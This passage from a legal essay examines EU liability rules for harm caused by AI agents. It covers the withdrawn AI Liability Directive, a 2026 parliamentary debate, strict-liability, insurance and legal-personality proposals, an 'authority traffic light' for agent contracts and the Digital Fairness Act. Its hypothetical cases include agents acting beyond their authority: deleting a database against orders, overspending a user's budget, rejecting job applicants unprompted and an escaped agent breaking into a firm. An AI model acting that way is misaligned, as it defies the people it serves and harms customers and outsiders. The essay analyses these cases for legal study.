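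This reply is convincing when the victim is a person whom an agent injures, a consumer who loses private data, or a customer with a good contract. But supporters of the gap argument are usually concerned with strangers, such as a firm that an escaped agent breaks into or someone who loses money because of an agent she has never heard of.

Suppose the business customer in the deletion case is an online shop, and a courier firm loses €20,000 because the shop has no parcels to send during the outage. The courier has no contract with the company that used the agent, and nobody damaged its property. In Germany it would probably recover nothing in negligence, however careless the company was. The same would be true if a human engineer had deleted the database. German law deliberately limits claims for pure economic loss, and anyone who wants an exception for AI agents has to explain why the agents'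 victims deserve more than the victims of a careless engineer.

It is easier to argue that the gap is specific to AI when a company replaces a person with software. If a human engineer deletes the database against orders, section 278 of the German Civil Code makes his company liable to its customer, even if the company was careful. If an agent does the same, the customer of a careful company wins only if the court extends that section to software. The customer loses protection because of a staffing decision it had no part in and may not know about.

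Courts could close this gap by accepting the analogy, but only if someone brings a case that persuades them. Uncertainty about the law discourages small claims most. Suppose a rejected job applicant has a claim worth €3,000, an even chance of winning, and costs of €3,000 if she loses. She probably won't sue, because on average she would gain nothing. A business with the same chance of winning €200,000, and €40,000 in costs if it loses, might well sue, because it would gain €80,000 on average.

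### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In September 2022, the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make fault easier to prove in non-contractual claims. National law would still have decided what counts as fault and which losses a victim can claim for, but the directive would have given claimants two kinds of help with evidence.

One proposed measure was a duty to disclose evidence. If a victim asked for evidence about a high-risk system and was refused, she could ask a court to order the provider or deployer to hand it over. She could do this before suing if she had enough evidence to make her claim plausible. If a defendant in a damages case disobeyed such an order, the court would presume the breach of the duty of care that the evidence was meant to prove.

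The other was a presumption of causation, which linked the defendant's fault to what the AI system did. It generally required three things:

- The defendant broke a duty directly intended to protect against this kind of damage.
- It was reasonably likely that this breach influenced the system's output, or its failure to produce one.
- The output, or the lack of one, caused the damage.

The defendant could rebut the presumption. For a system that was not high-risk, the presumption applied only if the court found it excessively difficult for the claimant to prove the link.

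The directive would have worked best for an applicant whom a high-risk recruitment agent rejected. Suppose the provider's instructions tell the company to have a human review every rejection, and the company skips the review. The applicant could use the disclosure duty to obtain the logs and prove the breach, and the court could then presume that the missing review led to her rejection. The company could still show that a reviewer would have rejected her too. But in the applicants case, the agent was only supposed to tidy an inbox. If it was not legally a high-risk system, a rejected applicant could not have used the disclosure duty.

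The directive would have done even less to help the customer recover the €200,000. A coding agent is not normally high-risk, so the customer would have had no right to disclosure. German negligence law does not count lost revenue among the interests it protects, and the directive would not have changed that. In France, it might have helped if the customer sued the builder for leaving out an approval step, because the builder would then have had to prove that the engineer would have approved the deletion anyway. If the fault was giving the agent too much access, the customer can usually prove causation without a presumption.

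The proposal did suit claims over AI agents in one respect. Its recitals excluded harm that occurs when an AI system only gives advice and a human then acts on it. The directive would therefore have covered an agent that deletes a database itself, but not a chatbot that suggests the command to an engineer who then copies and runs it.

The Commission announced the withdrawal in its February 2025 work programme, because it foresaw no agreement between the Parliament and the Council. Commissioner Jozef Síkela gave the same reason in October 2026, when he told the Parliament that there had been "a big reluctance by the Council". *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) also connects the withdrawal to the Commission's drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive. Both explanations could be true, because a Commission that wants fewer rules has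 little reason to keep pressing for one that governments resist.

### The parliamentary debate of October 2026

On 22 October 2026, a European Parliament debate about global AI governance turned to liability in the EU. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal of the directive "a big mistake" and asked the Commission to bring it back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted a liability act that also covers the testing and development of AI, and accused the Commission of dropping rules to please President Trump. She compared AI companies to the maker of a phone charger that explodes, whom everyone expects to pay.

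Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member who led the Parliament's work on the 2026 amendments to the AI Act, opposed new rules. Stanciuc reports that she said the Act already gives the EU a full rulebook, parts of which are not yet in force. She also argued that more regulation would leave European developers further behind their American and Chinese competitors. But Soares reports that another centre-right politician, the German conservative Axel Voss, proposed an international inspection regime with mandatory testing, incident reports and liability requirements.

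Síkela defended the Commission by pointing out that the AI Act and the new product liability directive already cover certain aspects of liability. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's Executive Vice-President for technology, had gone further at a summit in Dublin the week before. According to Jahangir, she repeatedly said that the AI Act is enough to address the risks from autonomous agents.

Van Sparrentak's comparison is weaker than it sounds, because the new product liability directive already treats software much as it treats a charger. If an agent injures someone or destroys their private files, its builder can be strictly liable. The directive does not compensate a factory owner for lost production in either case, even if a charger burns the factory down. Van Sparrentak's demand to cover testing is more important, because it concerns the firm in the break-in case, which may have to prove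 that the developer was careless.

Kokalari's answer works better as an argument about prevention than about compensation, because a law can reduce accidents without settling who pays for those that still happen. It is reasonable to let the AI Act take effect before adding more duties to it, but none of the provisions yet to take effect will give victims a right to damages. Virkkunen's remark was also about addressing risks.

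The Commission doesn't appear to have proposed a new liability act since the debate.

### Proposals to make somebody pay

Most of the stronger proposals have come from the Parliament, whose resolutions are not binding. In 2017 it asked the Commission to consider rules for robots, including compulsory insurance and a special legal status. In 2020 it drafted a regulation on AI liability. In 2025 a study for its legal affairs committee by Andrea Bertolini, an Italian law professor, recommended strict liability for high-risk systems.

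| Proposal | Who would pay | For what |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability for operators (Parliament, 2020) | Companies that run a high-risk system or control its features | Injury up to €2 million; property damage and serious immaterial harm with economic loss up to €1 million |
| A single liable operator (Bertolini, 2025) | One operator, which can then seek recourse | Harm from high-risk systems |
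| Liability graded by autonomy (Parliament, 2017) | Those who trained or instructed the robot, in proportion | Damage by robots |
| Compulsory insurance and a fund (Parliament, 2017) | Policyholders and contributors to the fund | Insured damage, with the fund for uninsured cases |
| Legal personality (Parliament, 2017) | The system itself, from money others provide | Damage the system causes |

Under **strict liability**, the victim would not have to prove that anyone was careless. This would help victims when a careful company's agent finds an unknown security flaw, as long as the rule covered coding agents and the kind of loss involved. Both conditions are doubtful. Bertolini's proposal depends on the high-risk class, which excludes ordinary coding agents. The Parliament's 2020 draft had its own list of high-risk systems, which could have included them, but it covered economic loss mainly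 when it followed from harm to personal interests or property, a description that fits a company's lost sales poorly.

For systems not on the list, the 2020 draft made operators liable unless they proved they were not at fault. They could not defend themselves by arguing that the system had acted autonomously. This rule fits agents that exceed their authority better than the draft's main rule does, because a careful operator could avoid liability, but the victim would not have to reconstruct what happened inside someone else's computers.

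The usual objection to strict liability is that it deters companies from using helpful technology and hurts small firms most. A cap on damages weakens this objection by making the risk easier to insure. Contracts are a harder problem, because a deployer that has to pay without fault may be unable to pass the cost on to the builder or the model provider, whose terms cap what they owe. In the example with the €50,000 cap, the deployer was left with €153,000 of a €203,000 loss. Strict liability for operators would help victims in such a case, but the company that paid might have had the least influence on how the model behaves. Bertolini's proposal for a single liable operator makes it easier for a victim to know whom to sue, but it has the same weakness if that operator can't recover the money from the other companies.

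Stanciuc, citing Politico, reports that after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested a narrower measure, special liability rules for developers of models that can launch cyberattacks without human help. These rules would cover the companies best able to prevent a break-in like the one in our fourth case, but they would not help the customers of a firm whose agent deletes a database by following a bad plan.

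**Grading liability by autonomy** sounds fair. The European Parliament suggested in 2017 that the more a robot can learn and act by itself, the more responsibility its trainer should bear. Under this approach, the engineer's company would pay most of the loss if he had approved each command before the deletion, but the builder would pay most if the agent had worked alone for six hours.

However, the user often decides how autonomous an agent is. A company could shift liability to the builder by switching off every approval request, even though the builder supplied those requests as a safeguard. A court would have to distinguish autonomy that the builder designed from autonomy that the user chose. That distinction is useful when two companies divide a loss, but it would be a poor reason to reduce the victim's compensation.

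Kolt discusses a different scale, on which the case for applying agency law gets stronger as an AI agent becomes more autonomous. Users of the most autonomous agents might then be bound least often, because agency law lets a principal escape a contract that exceeds both the agent's actual and apparent authority.

**Compulsory insurance** already covers cars under EU law, and a guarantee fund pays victims when the car is uninsured or cannot be identified. Insurance helps a victim when a liable defendant has no money, but the insurer pays nothing if the policyholder is not liable. A similar fund for AI agents could pay the outside firm in the break-in case even if nobody found out whose agent had entered its systems.

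Insurers have a particular reason to be wary of agents, because thousands of companies may run the same one and suffer losses together, while car accidents mostly happen one at a time. If one faulty update caused a €203,000 loss at each of 10,000 companies, the total would be €2.03 billion. A fund would also need a source of money, and a flat levy would make careful companies pay for careless ones. In 2020 the Parliament itself rejected a publicly funded EU mechanism as the way to fill gaps in insurance.

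**Legal personality** for AI has the least support. The 2017 resolution suggested that the most sophisticated robots might one day become "electronic persons" responsible for making good the damage they cause. More than 150 experts objected in an open letter in 2018, and the 2020 resolution called legal personality for AI unnecessary.

Making AI agents legal persons would solve one problem. When a human representative spends more than he was authorized to, German law lets the shop claim from him, but an AI agent owns nothing the shop could claim. If the agent were a legal person required to hold a €5,000 deposit, the shop could recover its wasted costs from that deposit. But a company could also give its agent €1,000, send it to do dangerous work, and tell victims to sue the agent. The law could prevent this by requiring the agent to have enough capital or insurance, but it could require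 the same money from the company directly, without making the agent a person.

### Proposals about authority

Hacker and Holweg start with what an agent can commit its principal to, a question that arises before the harm that compensation rules address. They propose a three-part EU regime for contracts that agents make. The regime might apply only if the parties choose it.

The first proposal is a default rule that attributes an agent's contracts to the principal who deploys it, even if no human reviewed them. The principal would be bound unless the other side acted in bad faith or the agent had evidently exceeded its authority. This protects shops and suppliers at the user's expense. The main objection is that a user may pay for a mistake she tried to prevent, although she was usually better able to prevent it than the shop was.

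Another part is a list of transactions that agents could not conclude at all, or could conclude only with extra safeguards. It could include selling a company's core assets, changing its corporate structure, and making commitments above a threshold such as €1 million. German commercial law already limits human representatives in a similar way. Even someone with a general commercial power of attorney needs special authority to sell the principal's land. The list would protect a company from a catastrophic deal that an attacker tricked its agent into making.

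An innocent supplier might then have no contract. That is acceptable if the supplier knew it was dealing with an AI agent, because it could have checked the list. It is much harsher if the order came from an ordinary company account and appeared to be from an employee. The agent could also split a €3 million purchase into four contracts of €750,000, so the law would have to add up related deals. The list would do little to help in the four cases, because a €780 phone is far below any such threshold, and deleting a database or breaking into a server is not a contract.

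The last part is the "authority traffic light", which would let the principal publish standard limits on an agent's authority in advance. Private limits would not affect outsiders unless they knew or should have known about them. People would see the published limits as a colour, and other software would read them from a certificate. A separate signal makes sense because conversation with a chatbot is a poor guide to its authority, especially if the user is trying to manipulate it.

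Researchers have proposed technical systems for verifying an agent's authority. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) describes a verifiable chain of authority that lets outsiders check when and under what conditions an agent may act. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that a manager's approval in a chat application such as Slack has uncertain legal effect, and proposes approvals that the other company's system can verify. For agents that create further agents, it proposes giving each new agent a credential that cannot exceed its creator's limits. This does not by itself limit their combined spending, so three sub-agents with limits of €500 each could spend €1,500 in total.

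### Testing the traffic light on the phone

Suppose the regime applies to the consumer who told her agent to spend no more than €500. If she did not publish that limit, the shop had no way to know of it, and she would be bound by the €780 contract unless she could use another rule, such as the right of withdrawal. Hacker and Holweg do not cover consumer law in their article, but the regime would be fair to her only if she could still rely on it.

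If the agent carried a certificate with a €500 limit, the consumer would not be bound by an order above it. The shop's software could have checked the order against the limit, so the shop should have known that the agent was exceeding its authority. This divides the risk sensibly, because the loss falls on whoever could most easily have prevented it. In practice, the shop would probably reject the order automatically, and there would be no dispute.

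A traffic light has only a few grades. If green covers all purchases up to €1,000, the €780 order is green, so the consumer's own limit would stay private and she would be bound. The certificate therefore has to show her actual limit, and somebody other than the agent has to enter it, because an agent that misread "no more than €500" could also misstate the limit on the certificate.

A published limit may also cost her money. In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, buyer agents that revealed a high budget often got a worse price. A shop that reads "€500" has less reason to offer the phone for €430. The certificate could instead let the shop check only whether a given price is within the limit. But a shop that can make unlimited checks can find any limit up to €1,000, to the nearest euro, in about ten. The system would have to restrict each shop to one check per order.

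Finally, the agent might buy the phone for €480 and then order €300 of accessories separately. Each order is below €500, and neither shop can see the other's order. Only a running total would catch this, and the card issuer is better placed to keep one than the shops. For consumers, a payment token with a fixed budget may therefore achieve most of what the traffic light is meant to do, without new contract law.

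The proposal also creates a risk for people who deal with someone else's agent. Hacker and Holweg suggest that Air Canada's chatbot could have signalled that it had no authority to grant discounts, in which case any promise of one would have been void. But a passenger who reads a clear promise in the chat may not notice or understand a coloured symbol beside it. Unless courts checked that the signal was obvious, companies could use it to disown whatever their chatbots tell customers.

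The traffic light would hardly matter in the other three cases, because the applicants and the outside firm never relied on the agent's authority, and a database can be protected with ordinary access controls.

### Changes to the AI Act

Hacker and Holweg also propose three changes to the AI Act. For high-risk agents, the law or official guidance should set minimum intervals for human review and require companies to document the results. A company that redirects an ordinary agent to a regulated use, such as medical diagnosis, should become its provider even where only the original maker's intention matters under product law. Model providers should have to help such a company get the information it needs to comply.

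None of these changes would give a victim money, though the records could help her prove a claim. A daily review of sent mail would have limited the damage in the applicants case to one day of rejections. But that duty would apply only to high-risk agents, and an agent meant only to tidy mail may not count as high-risk. The rule on redirected agents is also written for cases where a company chose the new use, so it does not help when the agent started it by itself.

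They also consider a more ambitious change, regulating widely used "base agents" in the same way as general-purpose models. One of their examples is a coding agent that installs security updates on computers around the world, which could do enormous damage but fits none of the Act's high-risk categories. Assessing such an agent once, at its source, would be more efficient than leaving the work to every company that uses it. The objections are that much of the risk comes from the underlying model, whose provider already has duties, and that another layer of rules would burden small builders.

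They conclude that there is "no major urgency" for such a reform, partly because civil liability can correct harm afterwards. Their confidence in civil liability is justified for an injured person or a consumer who loses private data, but less so for the courier firm that lost €20,000.

### The Digital Fairness Act

The newest proposal is a consumer law, the Digital Fairness Act, which the Commission presented on 11 November 2026. It would replace the EU's directive on unfair commercial practices with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. It targets practices such as manipulative website design, addictive features and influencer marketing. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, notes that it also has rules on AI agents that act on people's behalf, and Dolejš, in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, specifically mentions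 shopping agents.

The European Commission's proposed *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) is unlikely to settle whether the phone order binds the consumer. It deals with how businesses treat consumers before, during and after a sale, and carries over the substance of the present directive, which does not affect the rules on the formation and validity of contracts.

It could still help her recover money from the company that supplied the agent. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that a breach of the new digital fairness duties would automatically count as an unfair practice. Under the present directive, a consumer harmed by an unfair practice must have access to remedies such as compensation or a price reduction. If those remedies are kept and the supplier broke one of the duties on agents, she might be able to claim the €280 she lost, even though it is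 pure economic loss. The proposal protects only consumers, so it would not help a business whose agent overspends.

Much depends on what the final rules require of suppliers. Domínguez de Olazábal criticises the proposal for leaving people to protect themselves, for example by making them switch off addictive features. The same criticism would apply to an agent that keeps to a budget only if its user finds the right setting. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) leave open whether the proposal gives consumers a high level of protection in relation to AI agents.

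The Commission could fine companies up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover for certain infringements that affect consumers across the EU. The Parliament and the Council have not yet taken positions, and the proposed regulation would apply only 12 months after it enters into force, so it cannot help consumers whose agents overspend now.
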